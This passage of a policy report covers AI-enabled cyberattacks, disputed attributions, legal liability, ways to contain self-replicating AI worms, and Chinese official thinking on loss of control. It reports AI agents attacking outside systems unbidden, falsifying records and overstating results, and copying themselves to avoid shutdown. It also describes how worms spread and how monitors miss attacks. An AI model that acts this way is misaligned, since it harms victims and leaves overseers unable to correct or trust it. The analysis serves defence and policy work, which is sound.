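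These cases are not a fair sample, though. Investigators found them because the operators or their agents were careless, and a competent intelligence service would try not to leave its files on the open internet. Even the Zhuhai operator had emptied some of his directories and turned off response storage in OpenAI's programming agent, so Unit 42 could not recover those conversations.

An agent's log can also be false even if no one forged it. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work. In the Fengtai campaign, one agent wrongly reported a successful break-in, and others kept acting on the claim after more than 27 follow-up tests had failed. Investigators therefore need to check a log against the victim's own systems before they rely on it as evidence, and to consider whether someone planted it.

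Logs are most useful when the company that owns the agent keeps them and is willing to share them. In the Hugging Face incident, establishing that nobody had sent the agents required OpenAI's records.

### Beijing's denials

On 14 November 2025, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with Anthropic's report, but objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking. Beijing gives much the same answer to most accusations. In September 2025, after agencies from the United States and allied countries blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers for intrusions around the world, another spokesman said that China fights hacking in accordance with the law and opposes politically motivated disinformation (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies*, 2025). He repeated this in December, after Britain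 imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the UK's Sanctions on Two China-based Companies*, 2025).

Lin was right that Anthropic had published no evidence for the link to the state. But a government that denies every accusation would deny this one whether or not it was guilty, so the denial is not evidence either way. Responses from the US National Security Agency (NSA) are no more informative, because its officials neither confirm nor deny reports about its operations.

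### The Asian Winter Games

China's own accusations have become more detailed. In April 2025, police in the city of Harbin offered a reward for three people they described as NSA agents. The police said the three had attacked the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games, held there in February, and that the NSA had also attacked energy, transport, water and telecommunications infrastructure in the province. Zhou Hongyi, whose company 360 took part in the investigation, said some of the attack code was clearly written by AI. According to *Three NSA agents wanted by Harbin Police over cyberattacks* (Cui, 2025), he also said the attackers had used AI agents to copy large numbers of "digital hackers" and probe many targets at once. If he is right, an AI-enabled attack on Chinese critical infrastructure took place more than a year before Chen Yixin warned of such attacks, though Chen did not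 cite one.

The published evidence is thin. Chinese investigators said that 63.24% of the attacks they traced came from the United States, some of them from network addresses belonging to the University of California and Virginia Tech. *3 US agents wanted with reward for involving in cyberattacks* (Yuan, 2025) prints those addresses with half the digits masked. Both universities have received NSA funding or accreditation for cybersecurity, but many people use a university's network, and outsiders can hijack its computers.

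The investigators also said the NSA had hidden its part by renting servers in Europe and Asia and buying addresses in various countries, but an agency that did this well should not show up as a large share of traffic from the United States. AI-written code does not point to the NSA either, since criminals and other states have the same tools. The police published nothing that connects the three named people to the attacks. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) said it was also unclear why the NSA would have chosen the Games, unless it expected China to relax its internet controls for them.

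### The National Time Service Center

The Ministry of State Security made a stronger case in October 2025, when it accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates Beijing Time. The ministry said an attack on the centre could disrupt communications, finance, power and transport, and cause space launches to fail (Cui, 2025, *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*). It did not claim that any of these effects had occurred, and CNCERT's technical account of the case does not mention AI.

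According to a detailed chronology published by CNCERT, the intruders began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in the text-message service of a foreign brand of phone, and spied on more than ten employees. They took a network administrator's login details from his phone and used them to enter his office computer more than 80 times in 2023. They later installed a set of 42 tools and modules and moved further into the network. CNCERT also listed some of the servers that it says controlled the attack.

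CNCERT's best evidence that the NSA was responsible is the code of one tool, which it says closely resembles DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform, in its design and programming details. However, Malpedia's *DanderSpritz*, an entry in a German database of malicious software, lists public documentation of the platform from as early as May 2017, so others could have studied or copied it since. CNCERT partly answers this by reporting that the intruders had a more developed version, which would be harder to produce without the original source code.

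CNCERT also notes that several of the logins took place before dawn in Beijing, which would be afternoon in the eastern United States. But it puts two of the later sessions at nine in the morning, presumably also Beijing time, which would be evening in the eastern United States. The times therefore add little evidence about who carried out the attack.

The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* notes that neither China's allies nor private companies had backed the accusation. It first reported that China had provided no evidence, then corrected this because CNCERT had published its analysis. It also argues that spying on the centre would not necessarily break the cyber norms agreed at the United Nations, because the centre has military uses, but this has no bearing on who carried out the operation.

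### One standard of proof

A fair test applies the same three questions to every accuser. Has the accuser published evidence that others can check? Does that evidence fit the accused better than anyone else? Has anyone independent confirmed it? Each accuser here has an interest of its own. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, Hunt.io sells a tool for finding attackers' servers, and the Chinese ministries are answering American accusations.

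| Accusation | What outsiders can check | What the published evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025: Chinese state-sponsored group | A description of how the group used Claude | Which model |
| Anthropic, September 2026: operators in Hunan | A detailed account, without the records behind it | Which model; two people, on Anthropic's word |
| Hunt.io, July 2026: operators probably based in China | Server addresses, file fingerprints, quoted logs | Which machines and models |
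| Harbin police, April 2025: three NSA agents | Half-masked addresses and a percentage | A few machines at most |
| CNCERT, October 2025: the NSA | Some server addresses, a chronology, a code comparison | Which machines; a plausible case for the NSA |

By this standard, the public evidence is better for the time centre accusation than for Anthropic's claim about a Chinese state sponsor, and worst for the Harbin accusation. Hunt.io's finding is the most reliable of the five, largely because Hunt.io claims the least. Anthropic may still be right about GTG-1002, and the Harbin police about the NSA, since either may have unpublished evidence. But a reader who trusts one government's or company's unpublished evidence has no good reason to dismiss another's merely because it is unpublished.

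### Attacks that nobody ordered

When an agent attacks on its own, investigators may know which company was running it and still be unsure whether anyone has committed a crime. Most of the debate so far concerns American law, because the known cases involve American companies. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, assumes that a person meant to break in. Soon after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in July 2026, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's note to clients, whether a company could be liable under the Act for a break-in by an autonomous agent.

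Prosecutors would have difficulty because they must prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had told the agents to attack outsiders. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not pursue a charge under the present law. He also doubted that amending it would help, since such laws are supposed to apply equally to every technology.

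To show how odd this result is, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incident, they would read like an indictment that included a confession. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance. After a second, third or fourth incident, he argued, a company knows what its agents can do.

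Kajunju's argument is more persuasive about carelessness than about crime. The Justice Department's rule seems to require something closer to knowledge that a particular agent is entering a particular hospital's network, while a company may know only that its agents sometimes escape. Sokhansanj (2026) suggests in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that Congress may need to act. Other experts told Johnson that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, could investigate and fine developers.

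Civil lawsuits look more promising for victims, because they do not have to prove that anyone intended the attack. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, they would mostly have to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, that the situation is like owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked, when you did not want it to hurt anyone but knew that it could.

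The tiger comparison works for a company that tests a dangerous model with weak controls. It works less well for a small firm whose ordinary office agent does something nobody had seen before, or for an open-weight model that a stranger has altered. It also assumes that the victim knows whose system caused the harm. A Chinese power company that suspected an American laboratory's agent would probably need the laboratory's logs to prove it, and might have to ask a foreign court to order their release.

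## Containment: stopping a system that has spread

Containment means stopping a harmful system from spreading or acting further, and removing existing copies. A victim can sometimes do part of this alone. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents on 13 July 2026, but the agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so only OpenAI could stop them from attacking someone else. Responders therefore need to know where the model runs and who controls the machine.

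### Three situations

An agent that calls a company's model over the internet is the easiest to stop. The program on the attacker's computer only passes messages and carries out commands, while the model that plans the attack stays on the company's servers. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) points out that if OpenAI shut down such a server, the agent and any copies would stop together.

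The provider still has to notice the attack. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the procedure OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident. When the monitor that reads its models' reasoning raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Such monitors can miss many attacks. Anthropic ran its own monitor ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of them in every run and caught only eight in every run.

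No provider can cut off an agent that runs on downloaded weights, but whoever controls the computers it runs on can turn it off. If the attacker controls them, responders have to find the machines and then get help from the hosting company or the police.

A system that copies itself to new machines is the hardest to stop, because most of the machines belong to victims who may not know they have a copy, and a single missed copy can restart the spread.

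The first and third situations can overlap. A worm that relies on a company's model could reach thousands of machines and still stop as soon as the company blocked its account, but this would not stop a worm that carries open weights.

### A model of spread and removal

Suppose each copy makes *r* new copies a day, and defenders then remove a share *d* of all copies. Each day the number of copies is multiplied by (1 + *r*)(1 − *d*). It falls only if this factor is below 1, which means *d* is greater than *r*/(1 + *r*).

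If *r* = 0.5, every two copies make one more each day. 100 copies would grow to 150 in a day, so defenders would have to remove a third of the copies every day to keep the number steady.

| Share removed each day | Daily factor | Copies after 5 days | Copies after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 249 | 619 |
| One third | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 0.9 | 59 | 35 |

If defenders remove 40% of the copies each day instead of 20%, the number of copies falls by almost two-thirds instead of growing sixfold. Even then, they need about 44 days to get below one copy. If they start five days late, the 100 copies have become 759, and removing 40% a day takes about 20 days to bring the number back to 100.

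The model is useful for showing that there is a threshold and that early action matters, but it is too simple to forecast a real outbreak. It keeps *r* constant, although spread slows as the system runs out of vulnerable machines. It also keeps *d* constant, although defenders usually find the conspicuous copies first and may find the last ones very hard to locate. It treats all copies as equal, when a copy on a powerful server may do the computing for many others, and it ignores copies that return to machines the defenders have already cleaned.

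### Experiments in self-replication

In 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published the best-known early evidence that AI systems can copy themselves. They built agents on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, and told each to replicate itself on the local device. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine. The researchers concluded that AI had crossed a red line, and warned that people might eventually lose control of a growing population of such systems.

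The experiments are weak evidence for that warning. The agents followed instructions on a machine they already had permission to use, so the main obstacle was the difficulty of installing software. One of the failed agents had switched off its own model by mistake. In another test, an agent copied itself just before a shutdown, but only because the researchers had added code instructing it to. The finding was still a useful correction, because OpenAI and Google had been reporting the lowest level of replication risk for more capable models than the two tested.

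The same group then tested 32 systems, ten times each. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of them replicated themselves. The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10% of trials at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. In some trials, an agent working on an unrelated task discovered that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without being told to, although the researchers had constructed the situation. Their definition of self-replication still assumed that the system had access to the target device.

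*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption by requiring agents to break into a server before installing a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, although it installed a copy of an open model because it had no access to its own weights. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in only 6%. In one run, the Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

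The targets were easy, because each server had one simple planted flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. The study measured only whether models could replicate when told to. Air and colleagues cite a report in which AISI, the British institute, said it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. They add that Anthropic and OpenAI have both given replication less weight in their safety policies, even as success rates have risen.

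### The Toronto worm

A University of Toronto team and its partners tested the third situation most directly in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). They built a worm around an unaltered open-weight model published in 2025. The model was small enough to run on a single GPU, the type of chip that most AI models use. They released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. On average, it took administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. The copies made further copies, for up to seven generations.

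Patching the flaws that WannaCry used was enough to stop it. But the Toronto worm devised an attack for each machine it encountered, so patching one flaw blocked only one route. It could also use published warnings about flaws discovered after its model was trained. On three machines with such flaws, 41 of 67 attempts succeeded.

A single attempt to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time, but other copies of the worm tried again after a failure. Copies on weak machines sent their queries to copies on machines with GPUs, and if one of those stopped responding, another took over. Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect safeguards at AI companies would not have stopped the worm, because it never used a company's model.

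The network was much easier to attack than a well-run one. Every machine had at least one flaw and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. In the main runs, the worm also used a shared pool of GPUs instead of setting up its model on each captured server, and the researchers warn that this may have helped it spread faster. In separate tests, the worm set up its model successfully in 69% of 32 attempts. The study is good evidence that an open model can sustain a worm in a badly protected network, but it does not measure how far the worm would get in a well-protected one.

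The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Its growth averaged roughly 75% a day, which defenders could have offset by removing about 43% of the copies daily. The actual growth was closer to a straight line, so they would have needed to remove a larger share at the start and a smaller share later.

The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, so to contain it the researchers placed all controls outside the virtual machines, where it could not reach them. Any emergency switch also needs to be out of an agent's reach, because an agent with administrator control of a machine can disable a switch on that machine.

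### Why nobody can recall an open model

In clause 2.1.1(b) of Framework 3.0, on unreliable safety mechanisms, TC260 warns that nobody can repair every copy of an open model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can correct a flaw there for every customer, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version. The developer does not know who has the old version and cannot make them replace it, and an attacker has good reason to keep one with weak safeguards.

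People also build new models from open ones, and these can inherit their flaws. Sheehan and Singer found this concern in the 2025 Framework, which they describe as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. They were unsatisfied with its remedy, which is to better assess how flaws spread.

TC260 sees problems with closed models too. It says in the same clause that a single company designs their safety rules, outsiders have difficulty checking these rules, and users cannot adjust them. Elsewhere, the Framework lists foreign cut-offs of chips, software and services as a risk. A foreign provider's ability to switch off a model is therefore both a safeguard and a danger for a Chinese power company.

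Open models have also brought China large benefits. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says that they help broaden China's chip industry and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that they have put Chinese technology into everyday use around the world and may win China goodwill. It concludes that officials did not consider the open distribution of three leading models, DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, an unacceptable risk.

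On 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open ...", but also warned about the advance of AI, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre, asks how far open models are global public goods, and what new security risks they will bring as they become better at acting as agents.

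Business interests also affect whether Chinese companies release their models openly. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that, according to technicians at Moonshot, the company's research team preferred open release while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. If Chinese companies stop publishing their best models, they may do so to make more money rather than for safety.

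So far, policy seems to be moving towards a compromise. The Jamestown Foundation expects that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理) to balance the risks and benefits. Concordia AI reported in September that the developer of GLM-5.3 was releasing it in stages, and in October that new Chinese export controls were "not the end of open weight". A staged release helps with the recall problem because the developer can look for dangers while it still controls every copy.

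Staged release does not help with models that are already public. In a Chinese report by CBINEWS on the Toronto worm, Chris Inglis, the former US national cyber director, advised people to worry less about the most advanced models than about those already on the market. The worm ran on a model from the year before, which supports his advice.

### What responders can do, and what it costs

Cutting off access is the quickest response when the agent uses a company's model. The main drawback is that a false alarm could interrupt other users, such as a hospital or power company that relies on the same service, so it helps to be able to stop one agent without stopping the rest. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company's account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. A company can use such a product to stop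 its own agents, but it would do little against an agent brought in by an intruder.

Isolating networks slows the spread, which lowers *r* in the model. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing a network into small segments and checking every request for access, so that a compromised machine can reach few others. Doing this in advance costs money and makes the network less convenient to use, but operators who wait for an emergency may have to disconnect whole systems. If a bank disconnects its payment system, for example, payments stop just as they would in an attack.

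Seizing or wiping hardware removes copies and so raises *d*. Most of the machines belong to victims, who lose the use of them and perhaps their data. Police need legal authority, and the help of another government if the machine is abroad. Wiping a machine can also destroy evidence of who was responsible. The GPU servers that other copies depend on are sensible first targets, but responders would have to disable nearly all of them at about the same time, because the Toronto worm could switch to those that remained.

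Running equipment by hand can keep water and electricity flowing while other people remove the copies of the system. It requires trained staff, regular practice and controls that work without the network, and it may reduce output. Dubber and Lazar also suggest manual signalling systems that do not rely on the compromised network.

A more ambitious idea is to control the chips that AI runs on. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence. This could in principle stop a system that no provider controls. But Axios notes that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate, and that current versions would need strengthening against determined attackers. China would be unlikely to accept chips that an American authority could switch off. The licences would also not affect chips already in use.

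For the worst case, a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the US government, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three options that the United States could try alone:

- **Nuclear explosions in space.** These would send out electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, the electricity grid could suffer severe damage, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
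- **Shutting down the internet.** This would slow the AI's spread and coordination, but the network has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely, and essential services would fail.
- **Releasing another AI to hunt the first.** This would do less collateral damage, but nobody knows whether it would work, and people could lose control of the hunter too.

Vermeer, of the American research organisation RAND, concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable and that prevention matters most. His pessimism applies only to this extreme case, and he deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing networks and cutting power to data centres, which would be the sensible responses to a smaller outbreak.

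### Is such a system unstoppable?

A self-copying system needs hardware, which it has to pay for or steal, and it leaves traces. The evidence therefore does not support the headline of Gizmodo's *A Fundamentally New Threat*, which says the Toronto worm "might be unstoppable".

Hardware is the strongest limit on how far a system can spread. Air and colleagues write that only a small fraction of the servers exposed to the internet have suitable GPUs, and that finding vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. The most capable models are also the hardest to move because they are large. One model in their study has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 gigabytes. At the same size per parameter, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 2.7 terabytes and need about 35 of the GPUs they used just to hold it. Smaller models spread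 more easily but have generally been weaker attackers, though this limit is weakening as they improve.

A runaway agent that rents its computers would need an income to pay for them. Air and colleagues put the price of a suitable GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, so 100 copies would cost $2,400 to $4,800 a day. This constraint hardly applies to a worm that steals computing power. Guan and colleagues calculate that each new infection costs its attacker nothing. However, the owners may notice that something else is using their machines.

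Detection is the least certain of the three limits. The Toronto worm did not hide its activity, and it was slow because it had to query its model hundreds of times for each target. Defenders can also look for the very large file transfer and GPU use involved in copying and running a model. But both are normal in a company that uses AI, and a more sophisticated worm could imitate legitimate use. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intrusion. With *r* = 0.5, one copy becomes 58 in that time. The Toronto worm reached half its network in about five days.

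The control network of a waterworks or power station should be easier to defend than an ordinary office network. It normally has few or no GPUs and little need to receive a hundred-gigabyte file, so a copy of the system that reached it would probably have to connect to a model running elsewhere. Operators could stop the copy from planning further attacks by cutting that connection, but they would have to remove the copy and check what it had already changed before they could safely reconnect.

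## Loss of control among China's catastrophic-risk concerns

Chinese officials use one word, *shikong* (失控, literally "losing control"), both for an agent that exceeds its permissions and for an AI that competes with humanity for power. A warning about *shikong* may therefore concern a fault that an administrator can quickly fix or an irreversible catastrophe. Chinese texts use the word in four main senses, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

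### Four meanings of losing control

In its mildest sense, loss of control means that an agent does things its owner did not authorise. The government's May 2026 guidelines on agents list "operational loss of control" as a security risk beside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Given the other risks listed, the phrase most likely has this mild sense. According to TC260's Framework 3.0, this happens when stolen credentials, a false identity or excessive permissions let an agent call tools and open resources that should be closed to it. Operators who can still stop such an agent have not lost control of it in the strict sense.

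A system that resists being stopped is more serious than one that only oversteps, because people can no longer correct the overstepping by stopping it. TC260 treats this resistance as a fault in the model itself, for example when a model disables a shutdown program.

Loss of control in the social sense means that an emergency or a whole society gets out of control. Chen Xiaoping, who heads the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, told a Beijing forum in July 2026 that failures of intelligent infrastructure and out-of-control emergencies could cause public safety disasters. He also expected AI to widen social divisions, according to China News Service's *人工智能安全风险凸显* (2026). *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025) compares the worst case to Chernobyl. Weng, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains officials, argues that current safeguards address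 how an accident happens and what it does, but neglect who is behind it and what later generations inherit. His examples of inherited damage are energy consumption, "ethical debts" and the unravelling of society, all of which an AI could contribute to even while obeying every instruction.

The last sense is escape, in which AI leaves human control altogether. TC260 classes this as a "derivative" risk, its term for AI's wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. Framework 3.0 covers overstepping under the risks of using agents, resistance to shutdown under the faults of models, and escape under derivative risks. Most of what TC260 writes about losing control is therefore outside the section on agents.

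In Framework 2.0, TC260 also warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, according to Sheehan and Singer. Here, "loss of control" refers to the misuse risk that dangerous people might obtain the knowledge.

The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence of overstepping, and the agents' attempts to falsify their records are some evidence of resistance to oversight. The attack is much weaker evidence of escape, because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and the company could switch them off.

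### The Governance Framework from 2024 to 2026

TC260 published the first version of the framework on 9 September 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from the European standards project SESEC, states that its purpose is to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had proposed the year before, and to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. The framework sorted risks into three kinds that later versions kept: risks inherent in the technology, risks in its application, and derivative risks.

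In 2024, TC260 already wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. It said little about what anyone should do about this. CCTV News quotes Wen Yuheng as saying that version 1.0 concentrated on inherent and application risks and that 2.0 paid more attention to derivative ones. That is a reasonable summary of the emphasis, but it could leave the impression that TC260 took up the subject only in 2.0.

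In Version 2.0, dated 15 September 2025, TC260 added to the scenario that AI might undergo a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquired resources and sought power. It also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". AsiaOne reports that an expert interpretation on the CAC's website later described the principle as meant to guard against risks to human survival and development.

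The framework's new appendix on trustworthy AI began with human control and called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, which has more than 30 measures for people who develop, deploy, run or use AI. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes because it brought existential risks into policy. However, the evidence that AI could escape human control was still mostly theoretical, and the measures were general enough to apply to almost any dangerous machine.

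TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. CNCERT, the emergency response centre, organised the drafting of the previous version, but TC260 organised this one itself, with help from the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology support centre and others (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The new version makes three important additions on control.

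The largest change in this version concerns agents. TC260 gave them their own risk category and an appendix on managing them that is longer than the other two appendices combined. The clause on autonomous cyberattacks also comes from this version. TC260 kept the 2025 principle of preventing loss of control, but the principle now begins with the behaviour of agents. This focus on agents probably adds to TC260's concern with human survival rather than replacing it, because TC260 still lists escape among the derivative risks and, under another principle, asks for timely measures against dangers to human survival.

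A second addition is about self-improving AI. TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Each improved system can then help produce the next. TC260 calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what people can foresee and control. The word "already" is a notable change from 2024, when TC260 wrote about what a future AI might do. Self-improvement also offers a reason why a sudden leap in intelligence might happen, which the 2025 scenario lacked. If the process speeds up, developers would have less time to find a fault in one model before its successor arrives, and they would learn less about the new model from tests of the old one.

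The third addition is a promise to "actively study" shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. TC260 does not define a catastrophe in that passage, set a threshold or say whose agreement it wants, though it mentions international consensus elsewhere in its principles. Studying principles also doesn't commit anyone to adopting them. In the same paragraph, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation its "first priority", ranking it above preventing and defusing risk, which is the starting point and aim of governance.

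### Xi Jinping's speech

President Xi himself raised the risk of losing control of AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to Xinhua's full text of the speech, he said that AI should be a trustworthy tool and must always remain under human control. He called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control.

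Xi spoke four days before OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so concern at the top of the government predated the announcement, and the incident can hardly have prompted his wording.

Two months later, TC260 copied much of Xi's passage into Framework 3.0. The principle of preventing loss of control now ends with his list of laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response, followed by his words about human control. TC260 also presents the new version as a search for the correct answers to four questions Xi had asked, including how people should get along with machines that begin to think. The speech and the Framework are therefore not independent evidence of official concern. But the influence probably ran both ways, since experts had put the principle into the Framework a year before Xi used similar language and gave it much greater political weight.

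In the same speech, immediately after the sentence on human control, Xi asks countries to oppose overstretching national security in AI and putting one's own security above that of others. He later compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Party's seven-man top leadership, had also presented safety as a condition for going faster at Davos in January 2025. AI Safety in China reports that Ding called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", a probable but neglected danger, and said that a driver who cannot rely on the brakes cannot accelerate with confidence.

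### The regulator's warning of 1 September

On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, gave the regulator's most direct warning at a press conference in China. 央视新闻's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports five challenges:

1. AI has technical weaknesses that developers cannot eliminate, such as opaque reasoning.
2. Jumps in ability are overturning established ideas of security, and a risk of "extreme loss of control" is appearing.
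3. Agents with broad permissions, such as OpenClaw, can become tools for intruders.
4. People can misuse AI, with effects on public information, research ethics and jobs.
5. Some countries pursue "technological hegemony" through export controls and false reports about other countries' models.

Under the second heading, Wang warned that advanced models have become much better at finding software flaws and that agents in safety tests have attacked real systems outside the test environment. Wang concluded that extreme loss of control requires "high vigilance".

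The incidents Wang cited are examples of overstepping, so they do not show that an AI could escape permanently. It still makes sense to group them with hacking, because developers confine agents with software, and an agent that can find and exploit software flaws is more likely to get out. Every improvement in hacking ability therefore weakens one of the main defences against loss of control. This helps explain why a cybersecurity regulator began to warn about it.

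Wang's heading on misuse is less dramatic than it may appear in English. AI Safety in China covered the warning period under the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". Wang said that AI makes it easier to enter sensitive fields such as biology and genetics and could lead researchers to cross ethical limits. That could include creating a dangerous virus, but Wang did not mention weapons or terrorists.

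### Cyberattacks, weapons and runaway AI compared

Chinese institutions do not give the three dangers the same attention. Their priorities also vary with each institution's job, as three statements from late 2025 and 2026 illustrate:

| Source | Cyberattacks using AI | Biological and chemical misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council's arms control white paper, November 2025 | The cyber section does not mention AI | AI and dual-use chemicals are an "increasingly prominent" risk; the biological section does not mention AI | Weapons must stay under human control |
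| CAICT report, November 2025 | Tests of 15 coding models, with two rated high risk | Absent | Medium-to-low priority |
| CAC official, September 2026 | AI makes attacks easier and defence harder | A matter of research ethics | An "extreme" risk that requires high vigilance |

The white paper may draw attention to chemicals for diplomatic reasons. AI Safety in China notes that China had recently helped host a workshop on AI with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which the government may have wanted to publicize. The white paper was apparently the first central government policy document to highlight a danger from AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both peaceful and military uses. Other official bodies had already discussed AI in connection with biology and nuclear weapons.

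Researchers are often more specific than officials. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has warned that someone could remove a model's safeguards and use it to obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological material. She points out that no binding treaty covers this combination of AI and biological risk, and that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks binding verification. Like the Chinese argument about hacking, hers is that AI supplies expertise that most people used to lack. The evidence on hacking includes real victims and success rates published by Chinese laboratories, while the official warnings about biology and chemistry rest on what the models might know.

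The remedies differ too. In 2025, TC260 proposed that developers exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data. This suits open-weight models, because a user can remove a refusal more easily than supply knowledge the model never had. However, TC260 itself warned that extremists might obtain the knowledge through retrieval, in which a model looks up outside documents while answering, and filtering training data does not prevent that. Filtering is also nearly useless against cyberattacks, because a model that finds flaws so that owners can repair them has the same skill an attacker needs.

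TC260 relies on human decisions and emergency switches to address loss of control. These work well when an agent oversteps by mistake, but if an agent resists, they work only if it can't reach the switch, and a person who approves hundreds of actions a day may notice little. The proposed remedy for loss of control therefore depends more on the AI cooperating than the remedy for biological misuse does, even though official language gives loss of control more prominence.

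### Scientists and the safety network

Chinese scientists raised these dangers before TC260 did. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that produce joint statements. The statement's signatories, including Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, proposed five red lines for AI systems: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking undue power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks by themselves, and deceiving their developers or regulators about these abilities.

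Two months later, several of the same people published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024). The paper warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University co-wrote the paper, and Tsinghua published a full Chinese translation.

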